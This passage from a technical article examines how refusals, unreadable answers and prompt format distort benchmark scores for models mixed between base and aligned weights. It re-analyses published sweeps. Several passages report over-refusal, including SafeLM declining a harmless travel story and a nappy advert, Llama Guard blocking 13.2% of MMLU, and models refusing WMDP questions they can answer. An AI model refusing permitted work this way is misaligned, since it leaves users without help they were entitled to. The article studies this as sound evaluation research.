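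### Hazardous subjects and security tasks

Meta found few flat refusals even on biology and security tests, where one would most expect refusals to lower scores. None of the other models refused anything on the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The soft refusals came from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security challenges. Meta suggests that they may have contributed to gpt-oss-120b's score of 0% on the hardest group, where each of the other three models scored 12.5%. But judging by the reported percentages, this group has only eight challenges, so the other models solved just one each. Overall, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 challenges, more than any of the others.

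In a risk assessment, a low score could mean that the model can't do the task or that it won't, and someone who retrains an open model may be able to make it comply. Developers can therefore test a version of the model that lacks refusal training. Meta did not, because it assumed a malicious user without expertise in developing language models. It writes that a more comprehensive assessment would include such a version, and it cites OpenAI's work on the gpt-oss models as an example. The result would still need careful interpretation on an interpolation path, because a separately trained version has different weights from the α = 1 endpoint and may differ from it in more than refusals.

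The multiple-choice format may help explain why refusals on WMDP are so rare. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared each of WMDP's 3,668 questions with an open-ended version, which they made by removing the answer options and rewording the question where necessary. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each open-ended question ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times, and the researchers searched the replies for refusal phrases. For the multiple-choice version, they looked only at the most likely first token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

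Llama refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions, and Qwen refused far fewer. In multiple-choice form, both models almost always answered with a letter, even on questions that Llama had refused in most open-ended attempts. Inside the models, the probability of a refusal built up gradually over many layers for open-ended prompts. For multiple-choice prompts, it stayed near zero, and the models settled on a letter within a few middle layers.

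These results apply most directly to tests scored on a single answer letter. A test that lets the model write out its reasoning first gives it more room to refuse, though Meta let gpt-oss-120b reason at length and still recorded a refusal rate of at most 1.7% on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. A benchmark's subject alone doesn't predict its refusal rate, because an open-ended biology test could have many more refusals than a multiple-choice test on the same material.

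### Which questions models refuse

The WMDP comparison provides some evidence on whether models can correctly answer questions they refuse, because the multiple-choice version tests the same material that they refuse in open form. Epifantsev and colleagues found roughly the same multiple-choice accuracy for questions that Llama never refused, sometimes refused and mostly refused. In several subject areas, accuracy on the mostly refused questions was equal or higher. They found no statistically significant correlation between refusals and correct answers.

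So a refusal on this test isn't a sign of ignorance, and a scorer that counts refusals as wrong will often penalize the model on questions it can answer. This also suggests that a, the accuracy on readable attempts, may not change much when refused WMDP questions drop out. However, the evidence comes from only two models with about 8 billion parameters, and one analysis had just 67 refused questions for Qwen, so a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

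Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Alignment Veto*, using survey questions about values in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model refused a question, they compared the probabilities it had given to the permitted answers at the first token of its reply with how people in each country had responded. On sensitive topics such as religious tolerance and domestic violence, agreement was 0.718 for refused questions and 0.690 for answered ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap is small, and the two groups contain different questions. Still, if models refused mainly because they lacked the information, we would expect agreement to be clearly lower for the refused questions.

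None of these studies lists the individual MMLU or GPQA questions that aligned models refused. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which studies refusal training for hazardous biology, singles out MMLU's virology questions as close enough to that material that a model could overgeneralize and refuse them too. If refusals are concentrated in one subject, a low average rate could be misleading. MMLU's full test set has 14,042 questions, so Gemma's rate of 0.2% would be about 28 refusals. If all 28 were among the 166 virology questions, the refusal rate in that subject would be 17%. There is no evidence that they were, but this would be easy to check and would matter to anyone comparing MMLU subjects along a path between base and aligned weights.

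### When refusals are too rare to matter

Refusals seem rare enough to ignore on many ordinary benchmarks. A refusal rate of 0.2% can lower a score by at most 0.2 points. Gemma's 1.5% on GPQA Diamond amounts to three of the 198 questions, and can lower the score by at most 1.5 points, while the sampling error is about 3.5 points. The mathematics and programming tests needed no correction for refusals. The invented table in the opening discussion of score curves used a refusal rate of 15% for the aligned model, which is close to Gemma's rate on XSTest and far above any rate on the ordinary exams. A real fall of several points on MATH between α = 0.5 and α = 1 would need an explanation other than refusals.

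Kim and Kim's experiment also gives little reason to think that over-refusal lowers scores on general exams. Their models trained with stock refusals declined many more harmless XSTest prompts than those trained on reasons alone, but they didn't score consistently lower on MMLU. The version with stock refusals scored higher for Llama-3.1-8B (52.3% against 46.5%) and lower for Mistral-7B (46.6% against 50.9%).

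But the objection is weaker for medicine and for open-ended biology or security questions. If Llama-8B would get 60% of its refused MedQA questions right, a 5.1% refusal rate lowers its score by about three points. A researcher looking for a small loss of capability from alignment training could easily mistake this drop for one. The objection also doesn't cover blocks by an outside filter such as Llama Guard, which had a 13.2% block rate on MMLU. Low refusal rates for the original aligned model don't guarantee low rates for fine-tuned copies of it.

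### Refusals by base models and mixed models

r can be well above zero at α = 0, even though a base model has had no safety training. Zahraei and colleagues found that base models barely refuse their survey questions, but *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that base versions of a Qwen, a Llama and a Ministral model refused 97.5%, 47.5% and 29.5% of 200 openly harmful requests.

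A base model can learn to refuse from its pretraining data. Web text may contain conversations in which an assistant declines a request, and some developers add such material on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. Such pretraining may also cause over-refusal. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives two examples from SafeLM, a model whose pretraining included safety data. SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, and it refused to help with a nappy advertisement because the product was for children.

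How often a base model refuses also depends on how its reply begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first few words of the reply for the base model Olmo-3-7B and let it continue. After an opening apology, it refused both harmful and harmless XSTest prompts, including a harmless one about stopping a Python program. After an opening that usually leads into reasoning, its refusals were more selective and closer to those of its aligned versions. They also cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found earlier that base models refuse. Since the prompt format influences how a reply begins, a base model could refuse at different rates with and without a chat template.

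Base models may even decline more often than aligned ones on some tests. Epifantsev and colleagues describe an experiment by Góral and colleagues (2025) that used multiple-choice questions with only wrong options. Aligned models tended to pick one anyway, while base models more readily declined to choose. Declining is the correct response to such questions, not over-refusal, but the result is another reason to measure r at α = 0 instead of assuming a value.

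None of these studies measured refusals on benchmark questions at intermediate values of α. The closest substitute is a series of training checkpoints. Zahraei and colleagues tested OLMo-3-32B after instruction tuning, then after preference training, and then after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model's refusal rate on 29 sensitive survey questions rose from 9.3% to 18.6% to 35.7%. Its agreement with human responses on the questions it answered rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there, so refusals increased without an apparent loss of accuracy.

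However, refusals may change differently across weight mixes than across training checkpoints. As with the end-of-turn marker, there may be a threshold α above which a refusal becomes the most likely reply, and this threshold could differ between questions. The closer together the thresholds are, the more suddenly r would then rise across the whole benchmark. Without measurements at each α, there is no good way to tell how suddenly r will rise along a particular path.

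## Measured score curves between base and aligned models

The refusal rate and the share of unreadable answers at each α would show where on the path each distortion begins. The published curves discussed here show only the score, which combines both distortions with accuracy. They are still informative because researchers have tested the same mixed models on several benchmarks and produced the mixes in more than one way. Two mixes with nearly identical weights should get nearly identical scores on every benchmark, but in one of the most detailed sweeps, some such pairs score differently on at least one.

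### Early curves and the alignment tax

Researchers first drew curves like these to study the "alignment tax", the loss of pretrained abilities that can accompany alignment training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, then gave it preference training through reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF). In each round, the model wrote several replies to every prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected replies.

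Lin and colleagues found that as the reward rose during preference training, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. They also averaged the weights from before and after preference training in different proportions and plotted reward against benchmark scores. Giving up some reward recovered some of the lost score. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including early stopping and penalties for moving the weights too far. It also beat continued training on pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when that data was up to four times as large as the preference data.

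These curves, from Lin and colleagues, start at an instruction-tuned model rather than the base model. Hu and colleagues, who ran the sweep described below, mistakenly write that Lin and colleagues interpolated from the pretrained model. Because both endpoints had already learned to follow requests, the curves can't show formatting failures near the base model.

Some of the losses may reflect a change in answer style rather than forgetting. Lin and colleagues scored reading comprehension with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and translation with BLEU, which compares short runs of words. A model that adds a friendly sentence to each answer loses points on both, even if it reads and translates as well as before.

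### The Hu, Minixhofer and Collier sweep

Hu and colleagues published their sweep in the 2026 Findings of the ACL. They mixed the base and aligned versions of seven models: Gemma-3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B. They varied α in steps of 0.1 and used up to three mixing methods, and their results table lists 179 mixes. The methods were SLERP, the straight-line mix, and DARE-TIES, which drops a random part of the weight changes and enlarges the rest before adding them to the base model. They report no straight-line results for Llama.

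The table gives percent accuracy for Gemma-3-12B. All scores except WMDP are for models mixed with SLERP. The WMDP scores come from a separate safety evaluation, and the paper doesn't give its mixing method or number of examples.

| Benchmark | Solved examples in the prompt | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | not stated | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
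| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 33.1 | 33.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions, up to ten options) | 5 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
| BBH (23 reasoning tasks) | 3 | 54.3 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 63.3 |
| MATH Level 5 (its hardest problems) | 4 | 16.3 | 43.0 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 0 | 19.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

A researcher would draw different conclusions from these models depending on the benchmark. WMDP scores vary by at most 2.6 points across the whole path, so capability looks constant. The MMLU-Pro score rises slightly to a peak of 44.3% at α = 0.4, then falls 4.4 points by the end of the path. On MATH, the aligned model scores more than three times as high as the base model.

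These results could all be accurate, since a model can improve at mathematics while losing some factual knowledge. But the pattern also matches the scoring method. Hu and colleagues report calibration for GPQA, MMLU-Pro and BBH, which requires a probability for each option, so they evidently used likelihood scoring there. MATH and IFEval require the model to write a response. Their scores rise by 39.5 and 57.7 points between the endpoints, while none of the other four changes by more than about nine points anywhere on the path. With only two generative tests, it is hard to separate the effect of the subject from that of the scoring method.

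IFEval is a poor measure of capability here because it measures the confound itself, by checking whether a response obeys instructions such as "write at least 400 words" or "mention 'AI' 3 times". Its score nearly quadruples along the path, which shows how much instruction following changes. The number of solved examples in the prompt doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because GPQA also used none and its score hardly moved.

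### Do mixed models beat both endpoints?

Hu and colleagues use the MMLU-Pro curves to argue that a mix of the base and aligned models can score higher than either one. For the 12B and 27B Gemma models, they report a peak gain of more than four points over the aligned model. The gains over the base model, which scores higher than the aligned model on this test, are 1.9 and 2.5 points.

The gains are small but probably not noise. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so its sampling error is below half a point, and neighbouring mixes have similar scores. Gemma-3-12B's score also falls steadily after α = 0.4, so the peak doesn't depend on the single score at α = 1. The evidence from GPQA is much weaker. Hu and colleagues cite a Llama mix that scores 33.0%, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the aligned one. But GPQA has only a few hundred distinct questions, so its sampling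 error is about two points, and picking the best of nine mixes tends to select a score raised by chance.

Qwen2.5-3B has a stranger curve. Its MMLU-Pro score climbs from 32.1% at the base model to about 37.8% at α = 0.9, with almost the same result for all three mixing methods, then falls to 32.8% at the aligned model. The last tenth of the path appears to undo nearly all of the earlier gain. The change in weights could cause this drop, but so could a change in something else at the endpoint.

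Hu and colleagues also tested Gemma-3-12B with more than 100% of the weight changes from alignment training (α > 1). At α = 1.5, its scores were 33.9% on MATH, 58.8% on IFEval and 29.5% on MMLU-Pro. At α = 2, they were 0.6%, 10.4% and 11.6%, the last of which is close to random guessing. GPQA and BBH scores fell as well. Scores on all the tests can fall together when weight changes really damage a model, which makes the disagreement between the tests from α = 0 to α = 1 more noticeable.

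### Nearly identical weights, different scores

For Qwen2.5 7B, SLERP and linear interpolation should produce almost the same model at any given α. The MMLU-Pro scores of the two versions agree to within about 0.2 points at every α, but their IFEval scores agree at some values and differ by more than 20 points at others.

| α | IFEval, SLERP | IFEval, DARE-TIES | IFEval, straight line | MMLU-Pro, SLERP | MMLU-Pro, straight line |
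|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.6 | not reported | 31.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| 0.2 | 35.5 | 35.3 | 23.1 | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| 0.3 | 40.7 | 41.8 | 43.3 | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| 0.4 | 44.9 | 42.9 | 27.0 | 45.1 | 45.2 |
| 0.5 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 0.6 | 53.4 | 51.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 45.6 |
| 0.7 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 34.0 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| 0.8 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 36.4 | 45.5 | 45.7 |
| 0.9 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 45.0 | 45.2 |

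The straight-line scores look erratic down the table because they fall on two fairly smooth curves. At α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, they follow the scores from the other two methods. At 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, they form a lower curve that rises from 23.1% to 36.4%. A threshold in the model, like the one described earlier for the end-of-turn marker, would explain this poorly because the scores switch between the curves six times. It seems more likely that some of the mixes were run with different settings.

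The smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, provides better evidence for this. Halfway along the path, SLERP and linear interpolation produce weights that point in almost the same direction, so the two mixed models should be practically the same. Their accuracy and calibration error on BBH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro match to every printed digit, and their MATH scores are 10.6% and 10.7%. Yet their IFEval scores are 24.8% and 20.0%, a difference of 26 prompts out of 541. The identical figures could be due to an error in copying the table, but if they are correct, the IFEval difference almost certainly comes from the test run and not from the weights.

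Llama's IFEval scores for SLERP and DARE-TIES are probably not comparable. With one-tenth aligned weights, Llama scores 14.4% with SLERP and 28.8% with DARE-TIES. Every SLERP score in that series corresponds to a whole number of correct responses out of 541, as it should, but eight of the nine DARE-TIES scores don't, so they probably come from a different version of the metric. The gap is therefore not reliable evidence that DARE-TIES preserves instruction following much better near the base end.

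None of this appears in the multiple-choice results. The three mixing methods agree very closely on MMLU-Pro, so a researcher who compared them only on that benchmark would have no reason to suspect the generative scores from the same models.

### A jump at the aligned endpoint

The last step, from α = 0.9 to the aligned model, produces some of the largest changes in the sweep. The next table gives the SLERP results for all seven models.

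| Model | MATH, α = 0 | MATH, α = 0.9 | MATH, α = 1 | IFEval, α = 0 | IFEval, α = 0.9 | IFEval, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.3 | 37.2 | 38.1 | 20.9 | 60.8 | 70.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.3 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 19.4 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 20.3 | 77.6 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.9 | 10.3 | 21.8 | 22.7 | 26.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.9 | 25.3 | 37.5 | 20.9 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
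| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.6 | 35.8 | 49.0 | 29.4 | 56.8 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 15.3 | 19.9 | 7.8 | 39.2 | 73.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B gains 13.2 points on MATH over the first nine tenths of the path from base to aligned weights and another 13.2 in the last tenth. Qwen2.5-1.5B makes about 89% of its MATH gain in the last tenth. Llama's IFEval score rises by 33.8 points in the last tenth, more than over the rest of the path. Sampling error on these tests is only one or two points. The mixing method also makes little difference, since the three Qwen2.5-7B mixes score between 34.6% and 35.8% on MATH at α = 0.9.

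One possible cause is that the researchers ran the aligned models with a chat template and the mixes without one, so that the last step would change the prompt as well as the weights. Hu and colleagues write that they took their prompting and few-shot counts from the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the leaderboard exists to evaluate models "in the exact same setup". But the chat template can still differ, because each submission has its own chat-template setting, as shown in *Feature Request*, a discussion on the leaderboard's site. In *Add fewshot_as_multiturn column*, the leaderboard's staff wrote that all chat models run with their few-shot examples laid out as turns of a conversation.

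A mixed model doesn't fit neatly into either category, so anyone who follows the leaderboard's practice has to decide whether to treat it as a chat model. The user has to make this choice because the harness documentation describes the template as an option that the user switches on. Hu and colleagues don't state in the paper which choice they made, so the template explanation is a hypothesis, although some of their other results fit it.

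On ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, Qwen2.5-7B scores between 57.8% and 59.3% at every mix but 82.8% at the aligned model. Gemma-3-12B rises from 58.2% at α = 0.9 to 86.4% at the aligned model. For all seven models, calibration on MMLU-Pro also worsens more in the last step than in any earlier one. Qwen2.5-3B's five-point fall on MMLU-Pro fits this pattern. Something seems to change at the endpoint even on tests where the model doesn't write a response.

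The Gemma scores on MATH and IFEval are the main evidence against the hypothesis. The 12B and 27B models gain at most three points in the last step. The 4B model gains 9.6 points on IFEval, but this is hardly a jump, since it gained 11.1 in the step before. Gemma mixes may do as well without a template as with one. Or the researchers may have used the template throughout, and the Qwen and Llama jumps may have another cause. For example, the mixed models may have been saved with the wrong tokenizer settings, or some behaviours may need more than 90% of the aligned weights.

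To check this, someone could run the α = 0.9 mix and the aligned model, each with and without the template, which takes only four evaluations per base-aligned pair. If the template explains the jump, the two models will score similarly whenever the prompt format is the same.

An aligned model normally runs with its template, so 49.0% may be a fair estimate of what Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can do on these problems. If so, the 35.8% score at α = 0.9 understates what the mix can do. Removing the endpoint as an outlier would smooth the curve, but the curve might still be too low near the aligned end.

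### How much of the rise in mathematics is real?

Gemma-3-12B's MATH score is easier to interpret because it rises by 39.5 points, from 16.3 to 55.8, without a jump at the endpoint. Unreadable answers alone probably don't explain the rise. Models refuse almost no questions on this type of test, so r can be set to zero in the score formula. If accuracy on readable attempts were the same at both endpoints, at least 71% of the base model's responses would have to be unreadable (1 − 16.3/55.8), even though the prompt contains four solved problems showing the required form. That seems too high for most base models, given that those in Lyu's study put almost all their readable mathematics answers in a box.

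Accuracy on readable attempts therefore probably rises along the path. Alignment training is a plausible cause, because it usually includes mathematics, either as worked solutions to imitate or as problems with rewards for correct answers. This could teach the model new methods. The gap between 16.3% and 55.8% is large enough that new methods could explain part of it even if a fair number of the base model's answers were unreadable.

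A math score can rise after alignment training even if the model has gained no new mathematical knowledge. A base model tends to copy the solved examples in its prompt, including their length. Alignment training may teach it to write out more steps and check its work, which helps on hard problems. Whether this counts as capability depends on the purpose of the measurement. It should count if the goal is to find out how useful the model is, but someone testing whether two models contain the same knowledge should probably treat it as another form of elicitation, like the choice of prompt.

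The first tenth of the path from base to aligned weights brings the largest single rise in score for both Gemma-3-12B (7.5 points) and Gemma-3-27B (8.2 points). A small share of aligned weights may be enough to make the model finish its solutions properly, which would explain this early rise. But real learning with diminishing returns could produce the same shape, so the curve is only weak evidence for either explanation.

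The Qwen curves are harder to interpret. If the template caused the last step for Qwen2.5-7B, half of its 26.4-point rise reflects the prompt, and the other half still needs the same analysis as Gemma's. For the 1.5B model, the mixes score between 9.0% and 10.7%, barely above the base model's 8.9%. The aligned model scores more than twice as high as the base, so nearly all of the gain appears after α = 0.9. That would be strange if the gain came from mathematics learned in post-training. The curve might look quite different with the same prompt at every point.

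BBH is a useful comparison because its scoring doesn't depend on reading generated answers. Gemma-3-12B gains 9.0 points on BBH, much less than it gains on MATH. Llama-3.1-8B gains 4.2 points on BBH and 5.0 on MMLU-Pro, while Qwen2.5-7B gains almost nothing on BBH and loses half a point on MMLU-Pro. Capability may therefore really change along some paths between base and aligned weights and hardly at all along others.

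### Changes of style between two aligned models

In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded how responses change along a path between two models, as well as how they score. Their main experiment mixes two aligned versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version answers fairly directly, while the Thinking version first writes out long reasoning, closes it with a special marker, and then answers. The coefficient λ is the Thinking model's share of the mix, so it doesn't measure alignment. Since both endpoints can follow instructions in a chat format, we might expect a path between them to avoid the problems of a base model.

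The table's AIME columns are based on 64 responses to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They give the percentage of responses that were correct and the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The last three columns give the same models' results on IFEval, based on eight responses to each prompt.

| λ | AIME, responses correct | AIME, problems solved at least once | IFEval score | Average tokens per IFEval response | IFEval responses with the closing marker |
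|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 0.0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 86.7 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 69.9% |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 93.3 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 100.0% |

Wu and colleagues divide the path into three stages. Below λ = 0.4, responses get much longer but almost never contain the marker that ends the reasoning. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the marker goes from nearly absent to nearly universal. Above 0.6, every response has it, and the responses mostly get longer again for little or no gain. The same stages appear in a larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the marker appears later, between 0.5 and 0.8, and in a pair of Llama models, where the transition falls between 0.4 and 0.8. The sudden change is therefore fairly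 general, though its position varies.

The IFEval score follows these stages closely. Both endpoints score well above 80%, but the score falls by almost 15 points between λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, then recovers by 17 points in a single step. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to longer responses breaking instructions that limit answer length.

One of their examples suggests another contributing factor. In it, the model must choose one of three short phrases and write nothing else. The mix at λ = 0.4 reasons at length, in the style of the Thinking model, and chooses an acceptable phrase. But it writes a special token meant for calling tools in place of the marker that ends the reasoning. A scorer that relies on the correct marker to separate reasoning from answer would treat the whole text as the answer and mark it wrong. The example also shows that counting markers can miss explicit reasoning.

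On AIME, the share of correct responses rises from 55.8% to 71.0% between λ = 0.4 and 0.6, but the number of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts stays at 27 of 30. The models seem to produce correct solutions more often without becoming able to solve new problems. However, the share of problems solved is a coarse measure, because with only 30 problems, solving one more would add 3.3 points.

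Longer responses can also improve scores before the marker appears. On GPQA Diamond, the mix at λ = 0.4 scores 61.3% and averages 5,634 tokens per response, while the Instruct model scores 41.3% and averages 570. Only 4% of the mix's responses contain the closing marker. The two models have different weights, so this doesn't prove that length caused the improvement, but it makes a similar explanation for part of Gemma's gain on MATH more plausible. Researchers could check that explanation by recording response lengths along the path.

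Wu and colleagues also tried swapping only some of the weights at λ = 0.8. When they left the Instruct model's feed-forward layers unchanged, the closing marker appeared in only 0.7% of the AIME responses, compared with nearly 100% before. The share of correct responses fell from 80.5% to 51.9%, but the number of problems solved at least once fell only from 28 to 27. The ability to reach a solution and the tendency to write in the Thinking style apparently depend on the weights in different ways.

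A further test replaced the Instruct model with the base version of Qwen3-4B. The resulting mix follows the Thinking model's format well. Practically all of its responses contain the marker, and it scores 85% on IFEval. It solves 28 AIME problems at least once, as many as the mix with the Instruct model, but only 67.7% of its responses are correct, compared with 80.5% for the Instruct mix. Because its format is almost perfect, this large loss of reliability shows that unreadable answers do not explain every difference near the base end.

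## Few-shot prompts and prompts without a chat template

Rerunning a test with a different prompt can show how much of a score curve comes from the prompt. Solved examples reduce how much instruction following a question requires, and leaving out the chat template avoids markers that a base model may never have learned. Both changes mainly help models near the base end of the path and can lower scores near the aligned end, so a researcher has to decide which prompt to use for each model.

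### How solved examples help

Few-shot prompts work because language models continue patterns. If a prompt contains five questions with one-word answers, the most likely text after a sixth question is another one-word answer. The model doesn't have to follow an instruction such as "give only the final answer", because the examples already show the format.

The examples set the form of the answer, such as a letter or a number in a box, and its length. A model tends to write a bare answer if the examples have bare answers, and to write out its steps if they have worked solutions. Examples also make it easier to tell where an answer ends. After answering, a base model will probably write another question, since a question follows each example answer. The scoring program can stop the model there and discard the extra text, so the model doesn't need to produce an end-of-turn marker, which a mixed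 model might not do until α is quite high.

All of this should lower u, the share of attempts that the scorer can't parse. Ideally it leaves the model's knowledge of the subject unchanged, but examples that closely resemble the test questions could teach the model something about the task.

### One question in three formats

Suppose we want to know whether a model knows the chemical symbol for potassium. In the zero-shot chat format, the prompt is a marker that opens the user's turn, the words "What is the chemical symbol for potassium?", and the markers that close the turn and open the model's reply. The five-shot prompt is plain text:

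```
Question: What is the chemical symbol for iron? Answer: Fe
Question: What is the chemical symbol for gold? Answer: Au
Question: What is the chemical symbol for oxygen? Answer: O
Question: What is the chemical symbol for sodium? Answer: Na
Question: What is the chemical symbol for helium? Answer: He
Question: What is the chemical symbol for potassium? Answer:
```

The sentence-completion prompt is simply "The chemical symbol for potassium is".

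The table gives typical behaviour for models that know the answer, inferred from the failures described in earlier sections rather than measured. The middle column is the least certain, because a half-mixed model may fall on either side of the threshold for a given behaviour.

| Format | Base model | Half-mixed model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chat | May answer, add to the question or drift into other text | Probably answers, but may not stop | Answers in a sentence and stops |
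| Five-shot plain text | Writes "K", then invents another question | Writes "K", then may stop or continue | Usually writes "K", sometimes with an explanation |
| Sentence completion | Writes "K" and continues the paragraph | Writes "K" and probably continues | Usually writes "K", but may treat the fragment as an unfinished message |

The five-shot format comes closest to producing the same readable answer from all three models. Sentence completion needs even less instruction following, but it leaves the form of the answer open. A simple scorer might reject correct continuations such as "the letter K" or "derived from the Latin word kalium".

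### How much examples help

The 2023 URIAL study, by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that examples can make a base model behave like an aligned one. The method places a general instruction and as few as three fixed examples before the user's request. Judge models rated the resulting replies from strong base models about as highly as those of some aligned models. The ratings covered qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, so they are weaker evidence of how a model would score on a capability benchmark.

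Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, measured how a single trivial example affects benchmark scores. They were studying whether a model answers better when it skips or repeats some of its layers, and needed a prompt that didn't itself cause errors. They gave six aligned models 10,000 questions from GSM8K and MATH, with a limit of 50 tokens per response. One prompt asked for the answer in a box. Another added a solved example, "What is 1+1?", with the answer 2 in a box. Neither used a chat template. The table gives percentages, and "unreadable" covers responses that had no box or had only a copied placeholder in the box.

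| Model | Score, no example | Unreadable, no example | Score, one example | Unreadable, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 16.3 | 3.0 | 19.3 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.1 | 99.5 | 22.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.7 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.5 | 98.4 | 34.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 2.5 | 19.2 | 0.0 |

Most failures without an example were of two kinds. The instruction showed a box containing the word ANSWER, and Qwen3-8B copied that word into its own box 43.8% of the time. Other models began to reason in prose and reached the 50-token limit before they wrote a box.

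An example as simple as 1+1 can't teach a model useful mathematics, so the large gains must come from better formatting. They also change which model looks more capable. Qwen2.5-3B scores 19.3 points below Llama-3.2-3B without the example but 3.4 points above it with the example. Two models on an interpolation path could swap rank in the same way if one were much worse at following the format.

However, all six models are aligned, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the gap between base and aligned versions. Measuring it would require running both endpoints with and without the example. There is also evidence that some gaps remain even with examples. In the sweep by Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, Gemma-3-12B's MATH score rose steeply between the endpoints even though every prompt contained four solved problems.

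The results also show why a researcher should rerun the test instead of dividing the old score by the share of readable responses. Without the example, 55.8% of Qwen3-8B's responses were readable, and about 40% of those were correct. If the unreadable responses had been equally accurate, perfect formatting would have raised the score to about 40%. The score with the example was only 33.7%, probably because the model had copied the placeholder more often on harder questions. Dividing the score this way would therefore have overstated the model's capability.

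Examples can help in chat format too. Westerhoff and colleagues compared a chat prompt with no example with one that presented the 1+1 problem as an earlier turn of the conversation. With the example, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 5.1% to 30.0%, as the share of responses without a box fell from 91.2% to 6.9%. Qwen2.5-7B already put a box in every response, and it scored 35.0% with either prompt. So the benefit depends mostly on how many answers were unreadable without the example.

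### When examples hurt

If a model already answers in the right form, examples can do little to improve its formatting and may lower its score. In the same chat test, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 22.1% to 21.6%, even though the example removed its few unreadable answers. As described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did worse with four solved examples than with the question alone, and its drop was much larger.

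Published studies may understate how often few-shot examples make a model do worse. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) studied how the layout of few-shot prompts affects classification accuracy. It left some models out of the main study because they did worse with examples than without them in preliminary tests. Its results therefore describe models that examples tend to help.

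The length of the examples matters most for models that reason before they answer. Even with the 1+1 example in the prompt, Qwen3-32B often began writing out a solution instead of immediately giving a boxed answer. On the hardest fifth of the questions, 75.2% of its responses had no boxed answer after 50 tokens, and it scored 5.6%, compared with 37.0% with a limit of 1,024 tokens.

Westerhoff and colleagues also found a rearrangement of the model's layers that made it answer almost immediately. On the same hard questions, this cut the share of responses without a boxed answer to 16.2% at 50 tokens, but the score was only 12.6%, so most answers were readable but wrong. The rearrangement changed more than the length of the responses, so the comparison isn't a clean test of examples. But it suggests that examples with bare answers could lower an aligned model's score by making it reason less.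 Worked solutions and a generous token limit are safer on mathematics tests, provided both stay the same at every α.

Examples can't fix every problem with answering, either. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on ordinary web text with added comments that express a chosen set of values. When asked to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, the finished models chose the first option about 95% of the time, whatever its content. This happened with zero, five and eight examples. A scorer can read all of these answers, so u looks perfect, but they reveal almost nothing about what the model knows.

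### Giving every model the same input

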